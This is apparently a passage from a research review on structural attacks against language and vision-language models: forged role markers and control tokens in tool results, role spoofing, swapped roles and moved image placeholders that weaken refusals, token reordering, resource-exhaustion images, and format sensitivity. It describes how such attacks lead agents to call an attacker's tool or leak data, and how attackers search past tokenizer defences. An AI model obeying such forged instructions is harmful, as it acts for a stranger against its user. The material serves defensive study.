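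Banning control tokens altogether might work less well, because the model could write visible text instead. When Zhang and colleagues left out the part of the attack that produces the control token, Qwen2.5-VL still wrote 845 tokens on average, 830 of them visible. They report no test of either defence.

Visible repetition is also fairly easy to detect. *Resource Consumption Red-Teaming for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes altered images that induce repeated output and make responses more than 26 times slower. But in *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization*, Ni, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the image and the prompt together and obtained long answers that seldom fell into loops. Qwen2.5-VL-7B took over 4.6 times as long to answer, and BLIP-2 over 36.6 times. A repetition filter would miss most of these answers.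 Limits on response length, response time and number of requests would still contain resource use, but they would also affect users who want a long description.

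## Forged role markers and misplaced image placeholders

Attackers can manipulate role markers and image placeholders as well as the end-of-sequence token. A model can mistake ordinary text for role markers and follow an instruction from a web page as if the user had given it. Most experiments use text-only models and measure whether the model obeys or refuses. A few alter the roles, the image placeholder or the order of the image tokens in vision-language models.

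### Turning a conversation into tokens

In a typical chat template, each turn consists of an opening control token, a role name such as "user" or "tool", the message, and a closing control token.

Role markers matter most in agents, which are models that call tools, such as an email program or a browser, and read the results. A tool result may contain text written by a stranger. If part of that text looks like the end of the tool's turn and the start of the user's, the model may treat the rest as a request from the user.

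The tokenizer, which converts text into numbered tokens, determines whether text that spells out a control token becomes a real one. In Qwen3, a family of open models, the tokenizer can convert one twelve-character role marker into either a single control token or six ordinary tokens. Both versions convert back into the same characters, so a reader can't tell from a text log which one the model received.

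Ideally, only the application can insert control tokens, and marker-like text from anyone else becomes ordinary tokens. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that this protection is often missing. vLLM is a common program for running open models, and in the version they checked, markers typed into a user message or tool result reached the model as control tokens.

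### The same text in two encodings

Zhan and colleagues measured how much the encoding matters, using text-only agents built on four families of open models. Each test case combined a user's task with a simulated tool result that contained an attacker's instruction, either to do something harmful or to steal the user's data. An attack counted as successful if the model called the attacker's tool in its next turn.

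The researchers compared forged markers encoded as control tokens with the same markers encoded as ordinary tokens. The ordinary encoding adds 7 to 33 tokens to the prompt, which might affect the model by itself. They therefore made a control version that kept the control tokens but split ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result into small pieces until the prompts were equally long. The effect of the encoding is

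gap = success rate with control tokens at equal length − success rate with ordinary tokens.

A further version had no markers and named the roles in plain words. The success rates, over 400 cases per row, were:

| Model | Attack | Control tokens, equal length | Ordinary tokens | No markers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | harmful action | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
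| Llama-3.1-8B | data theft | 99.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | harmful action | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | data theft | 92.7% | 27.2% | 8.0% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | harmful action | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | data theft | 78.6% | 39.3% | 57.8% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | harmful action | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | data theft | 90.0% | 89.5% | 41.6% | 0.5 |

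In three of the four families, encoding the markers as ordinary text cut the attack's success by 39 to 66 points. The extra tokens this encoding produces explain almost none of the drop, because adding them while keeping the control tokens changed success by at most 1.7 points. Splitting words right beside the markers made a noticeable difference only in Llama-3.1, where the gap still exceeded 40 points. In Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, the attack succeeded less often with markers in ordinary text than with no markers.

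The gap was smaller in AgentDojo, a test in which agents complete whole tasks over several turns. It was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for the larger Qwen3-32B. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, ordinary encoding cut the attack's success on Llama-3.1 from 22.5% to 6.7%. The attack succeeded much less often there even without ordinary encoding, which limited how large the gap could be.

### Why Qwen3-8B differs

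Qwen3-8B recognises the markers largely by their spelling. Capitalising the first letter of each marker in the ordinary-text version lowered the attack's success by 39 points in this model, but by less than 10 in the other models.

Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed this reasoning, the success rate with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, and the gap between control and ordinary tokens for harmful actions grew from 8 to 50 points. Success with control tokens rose slightly, so the model could still call tools without reasoning. It apparently needs to reason to infer a new turn from ordinary text, but not to recognize one marked by a control token.

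In an earlier experiment on the same model, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that splitting the markers had no effect. They measured the probability of the attacker's tool call, which fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues got nearly the same numbers on their own cases, although splitting the markers the same way reduced the share of successful attacks by 54 percentage points. On Llama-3.1, the probability fell from 95.5% to 55.7%.

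They attribute this to the probability being so close to 100% that it hardly changes under a weaker attack. The result also depends on how they measured it. They supplied the beginning of a tool call and recorded which tool the model would name, which excluded answers in which the model would have called no tool.

### A single learned vector

A token's number only identifies it. The model works with a vector that it learned for that token in training. To test whether this vector gives the marker its effect, Zhan and colleagues left the token sequence unchanged and replaced only the vectors at the markers' positions. Over 510 cases, the attack succeeded this often:

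| Vector at the marker's position | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Another control token's | 96.1% | 86.9% |
| The most similar ordinary token's | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| Average of the marker's ordinary tokens | 58.4% | 76.9% |

The ordinary encoding succeeded in 39.8% of cases on Llama-3.1 and 78.2% on Qwen3-8B. In Llama-3.1, a single vector could fully restore the attack, even if it belonged to an ordinary token, but the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary tokens restored it only partly. In Qwen3-8B, another control token's vector worked as well as the original, while the ordinary vectors did no better than the ordinary encoding.

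Zhan and colleagues suggest that models learn this in the later stages of training, when control tokens appear only at real boundaries between turns. The vector can then come to signal that a new turn with instructions has begun. The signal seems fairly general, because one control token can replace another, and the substitute in Qwen3-8B normally marks the end of a text.

Comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests, support this account. For each model, the researchers subtracted the score of the user's tool from the score of the attacker's tool, then measured how much higher this difference was with control tokens than with ordinary ones. Instruction tuning strengthened the effect in all three pairs, from 0.15 to 7.82 in Qwen3-1.7B, from −0.46 to 0.68 in Qwen3-8B and from −2.60 to 0.33 in Seed-OSS-36B. An increase of *x* multiplies the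 odds in the attacker's favour by e^*x*, so 0.68 roughly doubles them and 7.82 multiplies them by about 2,500.

### What a tokenizer defence can block

Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option that encodes control tokens in text as ordinary tokens, but it covers only the tokens that a model's configuration declares "special". Configurations often add the markers for tool calls and tool results without this label, so the tokenizer still encodes those markers as control tokens.

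Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which use 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these configurations, used by 255 models, the option missed at least one token that an attacker could insert. The count also includes markers that enclose a model's reasoning, so fewer configurations may miss a tool marker. The option missed no such tokens for Llama-3.1.

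Forged blocks made only of these uncovered tokens succeeded 18 to 51 points less often, depending on the model, than forged versions of the system turn, which is normally reserved for the developer's instructions. The omission still matters, because encoding these tokens as ordinary text would have reduced the blocks' success by a further 9 to 20 points.

A better encoder processes trusted and untrusted text separately and treats any control-token strings in the untrusted text as ordinary text. The application must therefore track where each piece of text came from. On 562 harmless tool results, this encoder produced the same tokens as the standard one. Its output differs only for text that quotes a marker, such as documentation about chat templates. One apparent shortcut for implementing it drops leading spaces and emoji, but developers could miss the bug because the shortcut works on the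 marker strings they would probably test.

The encoder can't stop an attacker from using other spellings. The researchers tried six preset variants of the markers, then searched 115 to 133 candidates per model on separate cases. The attacker's best success rates for harmful actions were:

| Model | No defence | Defence, preset variants | Defence, after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
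| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

In three of the models, the best replacement for the marker was an ordinary token with a similar vector, as expected from the vector experiment. The encoder is worth using because it blocks the simplest attack with little downside, but an attacker who can test many variants regains most of the lost success rate.

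### Role spoofing in newer models

Newer text-based agents are also vulnerable when forged markers reach them as ordinary text. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) studies "role spoofing" attacks, in which a tool result imitates the user. The forged text copied both the layout of a conversation and the way users write.

The researchers compared how often a model carried out an instruction from the user and the same instruction hidden in a tool result, to separate role spoofing from the model's general willingness to do the task. On AgentDojo's workspace tasks, GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8% of the user's instructions and 47.8% of the hidden ones. Across six commercial models, the rate for hidden instructions was 63 to 104% of the rate for the user's. In a simpler test with five kinds of office and household task, the attack succeeded at least 98%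 of the time on five models and 72.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The attack's success depends on how the application formats tool results. In AgentDojo's default format, which alters some of the injected characters, the attack worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Claude Opus 5. In JSON, another common format, the hidden instructions worked on both models more than 80% as often as the user's instructions did.

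Edelman and colleagues attribute Zhan and colleagues' weaker results with ordinary tokens to implementation, saying that the attack works on modern models "when implemented correctly". They may be right, but the studies also used different models and tasks, and Edelman and colleagues' attack imitated a longer stretch of conversation, including the model's own reply. Their results show that ordinary encoding doesn't reliably protect an agent, but not how much more effective the attack would have been with real control tokens.

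### Cues from content and structure

A model could reliably identify a speaker by finding the latest real control token that opens a turn and reading the role named after it. Edelman and colleagues prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, needs only two layers to follow this rule. But a model may not learn the rule in training, because easier rules give the same answers on ordinary conversations. It can judge by content, since short requests usually come from users and structured data from tools. It can also rely on anything that looks like a role marker, whether real or forged.

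To separate the effects of misleading content and forged markers, the researchers asked models whether a passage had come from a tool. Some conversations had misleading content but no forged markers, and others had forged markers around text that gave no clue to the speaker. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong about the misleading content but often wrong about the forged markers. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. The wording of the question affected the results, so they don't establish a fixed ranking of the models.

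A small artificial model showed how such habits could develop. After instruction tuning, it relied on content to identify roles. The researchers then trained it on messages whose content resembled that of another role. It learned to ignore this cue but became vulnerable to forged markers. Neither training stage had included forged markers, so it had not learned to distinguish them from real ones.

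They found a similar limit when they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from 2026. The table gives the share of passages it attributed correctly:

| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged markers in Qwen's own style | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other forged markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

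Each kind of training worked against new examples of its own attack but helped little or not at all against the other. This could explain why a model can resist many hidden instructions and still be vulnerable to a forged conversation. Training on both attacks might protect it better, though Edelman and colleagues expect that other attacks could still succeed.

### Detecting a mistaken role

Edelman and colleagues' own countermeasure relies on the software running the model, which can always identify which text came from a tool. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to estimate whether the model treats each token as tool output. If the probe's output indicates that the model is treating part of a tool result as a message from someone else, the software can raise an alarm.

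The researchers trained the probe on artificial conversations that were filled with random tokens and contained no attacks, then tested it on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. With an alarm threshold suited to the test data, it detected over 99% of the attacks and raised no false alarms on 2,156 clean conversations. The detection rate excludes attacks that failed to influence the model in eight attempts. The probe also did better than classifiers trained directly on attacks.

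At first, asking the model who wrote a passage worked as well as the probe. But once the attacker added an instruction to attribute everything to the tool, asking caught none of the attacks on Gemma and only 25% of those on Qwen, while the probe still caught all of them. Edelman and colleagues don't report searching for text designed to fool the probe, and such a search recovered most of the attack's success against Zhan and colleagues' encoder. The probe also can't detect a harmful instruction that the model correctly recognises as tool output but follows anyway.

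### Exchanged roles and moved images

Changing the structure of a prompt can weaken a vision-language model's refusals even if the request stays the same. In *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images*, Shayegani, Shahariar and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Phi-3.5-vision by moving the image placeholder, swapping the user and assistant roles, or doing both. Safety training usually keeps the prompt structure fixed and teaches refusals only in the assistant's role, so these changes take the model outside the conditions in which it learned to refuse.

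With the usual structure and an image, the attack succeeded on about 6% of one set of harmful requests for Qwen2-VL, 57% for LLaVA and 2% for Phi. Averaged over six altered structures, the rates rose to 24%, 78% and 55%, respectively. Phi was affected mainly by the exchanged roles, LLaVA by both the exchanged roles and the misplaced image placeholder, and Qwen2-VL most strongly by certain combinations.

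These rates average two automatic judgements. One counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and the other uses a model to rate safety. The two results sometimes differed widely. For one altered structure, LLaVA's rate was 93% by the first measure and 47% by the second. An answer without a refusal phrase can be harmless or confused, so the averages aren't exact rates of harmful advice.

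Shayegani and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' activations. They subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones to get a direction associated with refusal. The altered structures shifted the activations for harmful requests in the opposite direction, toward those for harmless ones. But the researchers calculated this shift only from successful attacks, so some movement away from refusal was to be expected.

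They then trained the models on harmful and harmless requests in all the structures. The average attack success rate fell below 3% in each model, and refusals of harmless requests stayed fairly rare. Accuracy on a test of questions about images hardly changed in Qwen2-VL, rose by 9 points in Phi, and fell by nearly 5 points in LLaVA. The training used the same kinds of alteration as the attacks used to test it, so its effect on other structures is less certain.

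Someone with a private copy of the model can make these changes, and a developer could make them accidentally by using the wrong template with an open model.

### Reordering the image tokens

Besides moving the placeholder, an attacker can reorder the image tokens. *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which a device such as a phone encodes the picture and sends the image tokens to a larger computer that writes the answer. An attacker on the connection could alter the tokens.

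In their reordering experiment, they swapped the positions of randomly chosen image tokens in six models from the Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 families, leaving the tokens themselves unchanged. With 10% of the tokens out of place, accuracy fell by about 2 points or less on three of four tests, which covered reading text in images, general questions and visual hallucination.

The exception was MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, where Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost 19.4 points. That result is hard to interpret because the model had scored lower than its 3-billion-parameter version even without an attack, and its accuracy didn't fall steadily as more tokens moved. The evaluation may have mishandled some of its answers.

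In the study's most prominent result, a drop of 88 points for the same model, the attacker reversed the sign of every number in selected tokens rather than reordering them. This drastically changes the tokens' content.

The closest any of these studies comes to measuring hallucination is HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions about images. The table shows accuracy with normal and reordered tokens, and with every image token set to zero:

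| Model | Normal order | 10% reordered | All reordered | All set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 60.0% | 59.3% | 57.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2% | 64.3% | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.6% | 69.0% | 64.8% | 46.4% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 69.1% | 68.2% | 60.2% | 55.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 71.4% | 69.4% | 58.2% | 53.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 75.1% | 73.2% | 60.9% | 54.3% |

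Reordering all the tokens lowered scores by 3 to 14 points. For InternVL, this drop is more serious than it looks, because guessing gets about half of such questions right. The 38-billion-parameter version scored about 21 points higher with the image than without its content, and reordering removed 14 of those points. The two smaller Qwen models scored close to zero without image content, far below guessing, so they had probably stopped giving usable answers.

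A lower score on HallusionBench can mean that a model makes more false claims about what is in the picture or that it more often fails to notice what is there. Like other yes-or-no tests, it is weak evidence about free descriptions. Zhang and colleagues also did not move the image placeholder. The separate experiments by Zhan, Edelman and Shayegani and their colleagues mainly measure whether models obey, refuse or identify a speaker correctly. None of the four studies applies a hallucination measure such as CHAIR to descriptions written with an altered template or a moved placeholder.

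Moving the image placeholder from before the request to after it could plausibly make descriptions better or worse. Each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the request tokens can no longer attend to the image, but the image tokens can attend to the request and are closer to the answer. Measuring the net effect would require comparing descriptions of the same photographs, at equal length, with the placeholder in each position.

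## How much ordinary changes of format alter the output

People writing prompts separate examples with commas or line breaks, label answers "A." or "(A)", and ask for the same description in different words. If such ordinary changes shift a model's results by several points, a similar shift after inserting a structural token may have little to do with that particular token. Most of the evidence on ordinary format changes comes from multiple-choice tests, many of them on text-only models, and very little of it concerns hallucination.

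### Measuring the difference

Format sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when the layout of the prompt changes and its meaning does not. The usual measure is the spread between the best and worst scores over a set of formats with the same meaning,

spread = max A(f) − min A(f),

where A(f) is the model's score with format *f*. Suppose a model answers 70%, 68%, 71% and 51% of questions correctly in four formats. The spread is 20 points, although three of the formats give nearly the same result. The mean is 65%, and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the mean, is about 8 points. Most users would never notice a problem, but an attacker who could choose the format would pick the fourth.

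The spread depends only on the best and worst formats, and trying more formats can increase it but not reduce it. Spreads from studies that use different sets of formats therefore aren't comparable. The spread can also be zero when individual results change. If a model gets only the first half of the questions right in one format and only the second half right in another, its accuracy is 50% both times, even though the result for every question has changed.

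### Separators between worked examples

In an early study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues found that changing separators, spacing and similar details shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a text-only model, by up to 76 percentage points when the prompt included a few worked examples. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning didn't remove the sensitivity. How well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another.

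Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character Can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, changed only the character between worked examples. They tried 30 characters, including the line break, on text-only tasks. The results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to mathematics, were, in per cent:

| Model | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Spread | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
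| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 (&) | 39.8 | 52.0 (line break) | 18.3 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8 (?) | 43.4 | 60.2 (!) | 29.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1 ($) | 49.7 | 65.0 (!) | 25.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2 (closing bracket) | 73.7 | 80.2 (!) | 16.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 (?) | 69.3 | 78.6 (@) | 45.6 | 8.8 |

(The published summary gives Qwen2.5-7B a spread of 23.5 points because it overlooks the dollar sign. The "±23%" in the abstract is also the whole distance from best to worst, not a deviation in each direction.)

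GPT-4o had the largest spread, but the question mark and the colon account for most of it. The scores for the other 28 characters lie within 18 points of each other. The spread also varied between tests. Qwen2.5-7B's was only 1.8 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and Llama-3.1-70B's was 40 points on a test of common sense.

Su and colleagues claim that changing the separator can put any model in the lead, but their full MMLU results support a weaker claim. Among the three smaller models, Gemma or Qwen leads, depending on the separator. Llama-3.1-8B leads only if the models can use different separators, which would make the comparison unfair.

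The line break was the best or second-best separator on MMLU for three of the five models. It was also by far the most common of the separators that Su and colleagues counted in one public set of training conversations, so the models may simply do better with a familiar layout. (That set wasn't the training data of the models in the table.)

A smaller test suggests that line breaks can help a model find the relevant part of a prompt. Llama-3.1-8B had to look up an entry in a list of examples, and its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The correct entry's attention score was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces. Su and colleagues calculated this score by removing parts of the prompt and observing how the output changed, so it measures the entry's influence on the answer, not the attention weights used to identify sinks.

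One remedy is to tell the model which character separates the examples. This raised the average score for all three models on all three tests, for instance from 49.7% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU. But it didn't always reduce the spread. Qwen's spread on MMLU fell from 25.0 to 15.7 points, while Llama-3.1-8B's on the common-sense test rose from 29.1 to 46.4, because scores rose much more with some separators than with others.

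### Fragile models or fragile scoring

Some of these differences may come from how the tests score answers. Many tests of open models compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and count the most probable one as its choice, without having the model write an answer. Other tests search the model's written answer for an exact string. Either method can mark a model wrong when it would have expressed the right answer in another form.

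Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models 12 differently worded and formatted prompts for each of six text-only tests. With the usual scoring, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the judged answers, but with 12 prompts that would require a standard deviation of at least 3.5. They may have meant 1.7.)

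Su and colleagues scored their open models by probabilities, so the same problem could have inflated their spreads. For GPT-4o, they extracted answers from the text with a fixed pattern, after a first pattern had failed. They also trained the smaller Llama-3.2-3B further on ordinary conversations, after which it scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU across all 30 separators, above the best score of the 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model is unlikely to contain much more knowledge, so many of the larger model's errors probably came from how the test presented the questions or scored the answers. They don't report the smaller model's spread before this training.

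But better scoring doesn't remove all sensitivity. People checked the answers to all 12 prompts for 50 questions from each test. On 27% of these questions, at least one prompt changed whether the answer was correct, rising to 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. A model's average can therefore stay almost constant while a user who rephrases a question gets a different answer.

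It is hard to tell whether newer models are less sensitive to format. The newest models in these studies, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, date from early 2025. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, both had standard deviations of half a point or less on ARC-Challenge, but so did the older Gemma-2-9B, so at least part of the improvement over earlier results came from the scoring method. Both newer models also answered about 96% of the questions correctly, which left little room for variation.

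Format still matters to at least some models from 2026. In Edelman and colleagues' role-spoofing tests, an attack that failed on Claude Opus 5 in one tool-result format often succeeded in another. These tests measured whether models followed forged instructions, so they don't show how much a change of format would affect an image description.

### Layout and instructions in multimodal tests

*Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested ten models that accept images, using 61 prompts for multiple-choice questions. Some prompts changed only the layout, while others told the model to reason, offered it a reward or gave it a role. The overall variation in the results therefore reflects changes in both format and instructions.

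Their detailed results make it possible to separate the two. Seven of the prompts differ only in how they label the question and options or where they place the instruction. The table compares these with all 59 prompts for still images, using accuracy on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions chosen to require the picture:

| Model | Seven layouts | Spread in points | All 59 prompts | Spread in points |
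|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.1–53.5% | 2.4 | 28.3–64.8% | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.5–55.0% | 3.5 | 20.1–63.1% | 43.0 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 68.0–69.6% | 1.6 | 59.5–69.6% | 10.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 55.5–59.4% | 3.9 | 50.9–59.4% | 8.5 |
| Molmo-7B | 54.9–56.7% | 1.8 | 34.1–56.7% | 22.6 |

Simple changes of layout made little difference. GPT-4o scored lowest when the prompt told it to act as a careless student who often overlooks visual details, an instruction that should lower the score of any model that follows it. The same prompt barely affected Qwen2-VL-7B, which scored 55.5% with it and 56.0% with the simplest prompt. Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that the commercial models are more sensitive to prompts because they follow instructions more closely. In this case, Qwen2-VL's steadier result probably means that it ignored the instruction.

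Prompts in structured formats such as JSON or Markdown had a larger effect than the simple layouts. Three such prompts raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.5% to between 55.3% and 57.0%, but lowered the small InternVL2.5-1B's accuracy from 50.0% to between 41.9% and 44.3%.

Small changes can also occasionally have severe effects. One of five badly written versions of the instruction cut Molmo-7B's accuracy from 55.9% to 35.4%, while the other four lowered it by less than three points. The researchers checked by hand how well their software read the answers of GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-38B, and found it was correct over 99% of the time. They report no such check for Molmo, so some of its drop could come from the software misreading unusually worded answers.

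### Wording and hallucinated descriptions

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions says little about how often a free description contains false statements. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked three models from 2023 to describe 5,000 MS-COCO photographs, using four different requests. An automatic judge classified the following shares of the descriptions as hallucinated, in per cent:

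| Request | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Generate a caption for this image." | 19.4 | 35.5 | 24.1 |
| "Describe this image." | 20.0 | 46.1 | 35.9 |
| "What is this?" | 19.5 | 68.8 | 37.6 |
| "Please restore the scene in the image with words." | 18.6 | 69.7 | 47.2 |

MiniGPT-4's rate nearly doubled between the first request and the last. Wang and colleagues suspected that answer length was the cause, because the request for a caption produced shorter answers and the lowest average rate. This fits the earlier evidence that longer descriptions more often contain a false object.

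They tested this explanation only on mPLUG-Owl. Raising the maximum length from 128 to 1,024 tokens increased the rate from 33.1% to 37.0%, much less than the 23-point difference between requests. But even the lowest limit was long enough for an ordinary caption, so the test didn't compare short answers with long ones and doesn't show whether length is the main reason for the effect of wording.

The judge is a more serious problem. It was a language model that compared each description with human-written captions, without seeing the photograph, and it agreed with human labels only 61% of the time. It missed about three-quarters of LLaVA's hallucinated descriptions, so LLaVA's low and steady rate may result more from the judge's errors than from how LLaVA behaved.

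The judge's errors also make it hard to accept the MiniGPT-4 figures as true hallucination rates. In the human-labelled sample, the judge flagged 57.8% of MiniGPT-4's hallucinated descriptions and 38.9% of its accurate ones. If those proportions held for every request, it would flag between 38.9% and 57.8% of descriptions, however many were really hallucinated. Three of the four rates fall outside that range, so either the labelled sample was unrepresentative or the judge's error rates varied between requests. The second is plausible because the labelled descriptions all came from "Describe this image". Wording probably did affect hallucination, but 35.5% and 69.7% are not reliable measures of how much.

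### Which prompts are equivalent

Measuring format sensitivity requires prompts that mean the same thing. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "intent-preserving" for variations that leave the user's purpose unchanged. One practical test is whether every good answer to one prompt would also be a good answer to the other. Prompts that differ only in the character between examples pass this test, but a request for a caption and a request for a full description fail it, since a good description may be much too long for a caption.

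By this test, adding "in one paragraph" changes the task, because a two-paragraph answer can satisfy the original request for a detailed description but not the new one. The drop in hallucination that Han and colleagues observed after adding the phrase is therefore a response to a new instruction, and would be a misleading measure of format sensitivity.

Instructions about the form of an answer can be harder to classify. GPT-4o scored 51.0% on MMStar when Ismithdeen and colleagues told it to respond only with a letter, and 62.3% when they required the letter only in the last line. Both prompts ask for the same letter, but the second gives the model room to reason before it answers. That probably explains the 11-point difference more than the layout does.

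The spreads above aren't a suitable baseline for Han and colleagues' insertion experiment. They compare separate answers to complete prompts, whereas the experiment forces a paragraph break into a partly written answer and leaves the user's prompt unchanged. The break is still technically a change of input, because the model reads its own earlier words when it chooses the next one, but the break can affect only the text that follows it.

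A better baseline would be how much CHAIR scores vary across the control insertions suggested earlier, such as a stray symbol. Even this comparison assumes that the insertions all mean the same thing, and if the semantic shift argument is right, the paragraph break means something different.

### Insensitivity can be a fault too

A model's output should change when an edit removes the meaning of its prompt. Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, using small models that control a simulated robot arm. They replaced the words in instructions such as "Put the [picture of a letter] on the [picture of a box]" with nonsense but kept the pictures.

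The researchers expected meaningless instructions to reduce success almost to chance, but all four models stayed above chance at every level of difficulty. On the easiest tasks, one model's success rate fell from 82.7% to 56.7% with random words and to 50.8% with random characters. Some success is understandable, because two pictures in order may suggest which object goes where. But users may not want a robot to act on a meaningless instruction, because it is guessing what they want.

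Two of the four models, both of which process images as grids of small squares, did no worse on the easiest tasks without the pictures in the instruction. One scored 64.8% without the pictures and 63.9% with them, and the other scored 67.1% both times. These models could still see the table in front of the robot, but they apparently made little use of the pictures showing which objects to move. The study didn't include chat models, so it doesn't show how common this is in models that describe photographs.

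A model's fragility to changes of format is therefore separate from whether it uses the image. One model may rely on the picture in every format but recognise less in some of them. Another may hallucinate with a spread of zero across formats, because it names a car in every street scene whether or not there is one.

To find out whether a format weakens the influence of the image, researchers would have to test each format with and without the image. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly with the image and 40% without it. In another format, its accuracy with the image is 50%, which is 20 points lower. If it scores 20% without the image in that format, the image still adds 30 points, and the new format has harmed something else. If it still scores 40% without the image, the image adds only 10 points, and the new format has made the model use the image less.

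## How structural attacks differ from other manipulation

A paragraph break contains no false statement and no instruction, so someone who inserts one can make a description less reliable but can't choose which error the model makes. Most other attacks push the model towards a particular answer, and many require only the ability to write text where the model will read it. Forged role markers share features of both kinds of attack, because they change the structure of the prompt but achieve little without an instruction for the model to follow.

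### What each attack changes and what it gains

In prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction in text the model reads, hoping the model will follow it against the wishes of the user or developer. The injection is direct if the attacker types it into the conversation, and indirect if the model finds it in a web page or document. In a jailbreak, an attacker tries to get content that the developer trained the model to refuse, usually by rewording the request. A typographic attack puts misleading words into the image, where people can read them too. Adversarial images, such as those that cause attention sinks, alter pixels instead of adding words.

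| Attack | What it changes | Where it enters | Access it needs | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph break | structure | the partly written answer | control over decoding, or a service that accepts the start of an answer | false content that the attacker can't choose |
| Delayed stopping | when the answer ends, usually through pixels | the image | internals of the target or a similar model | cost, sometimes false content |
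| Forged role marker | structure, together with an instruction | the prompt, a web page or a tool result | ability to place text | control of actions |
| Prompt injection | wording | the prompt, a document or a picture | ability to place text | control of actions or false content |
| Planted false detail | wording | the prompt or a document | ability to place text | false content that the attacker chooses |
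| Jailbreak | mostly wording, sometimes structure or pixels | usually the prompt | an ordinary account, or a private copy for changes to the template | forbidden content |
| Typographic attack | readable words in the picture | the image file or the scene itself | ability to edit the picture or put up a sign | false content, sometimes control of actions |
| Adversarial image | pixels | the image | internals of some model | any of the four |

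What an attacker gains depends less on the method than the table may suggest. Words in a picture, for example, can serve all four purposes. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) cites attacks that cause false answers, one that wrote harmful requests into pictures to get past refusals, and another that gave the model a different task. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) uses printed stickers against a household robot, and *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) looks for text in a robot's surroundings that makes its model reason for too long.

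Prompt injection can likewise produce false content. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* reports that injected text led three commercial models to give unsafe treatment advice in 102 of 108 trials using simulated patient conversations. The attacks succeeded in every trial on two of the models and in 30 of 36 on the third. One attack supplied fake guidelines and research findings, so injecting an instruction and planting a false fact can overlap.

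### A false detail in the prompt

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues planted false facts without telling the models to believe them. They wrote 300 fictional patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical sign or illness, and had physicians check them. They then gave the cases to six language models and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

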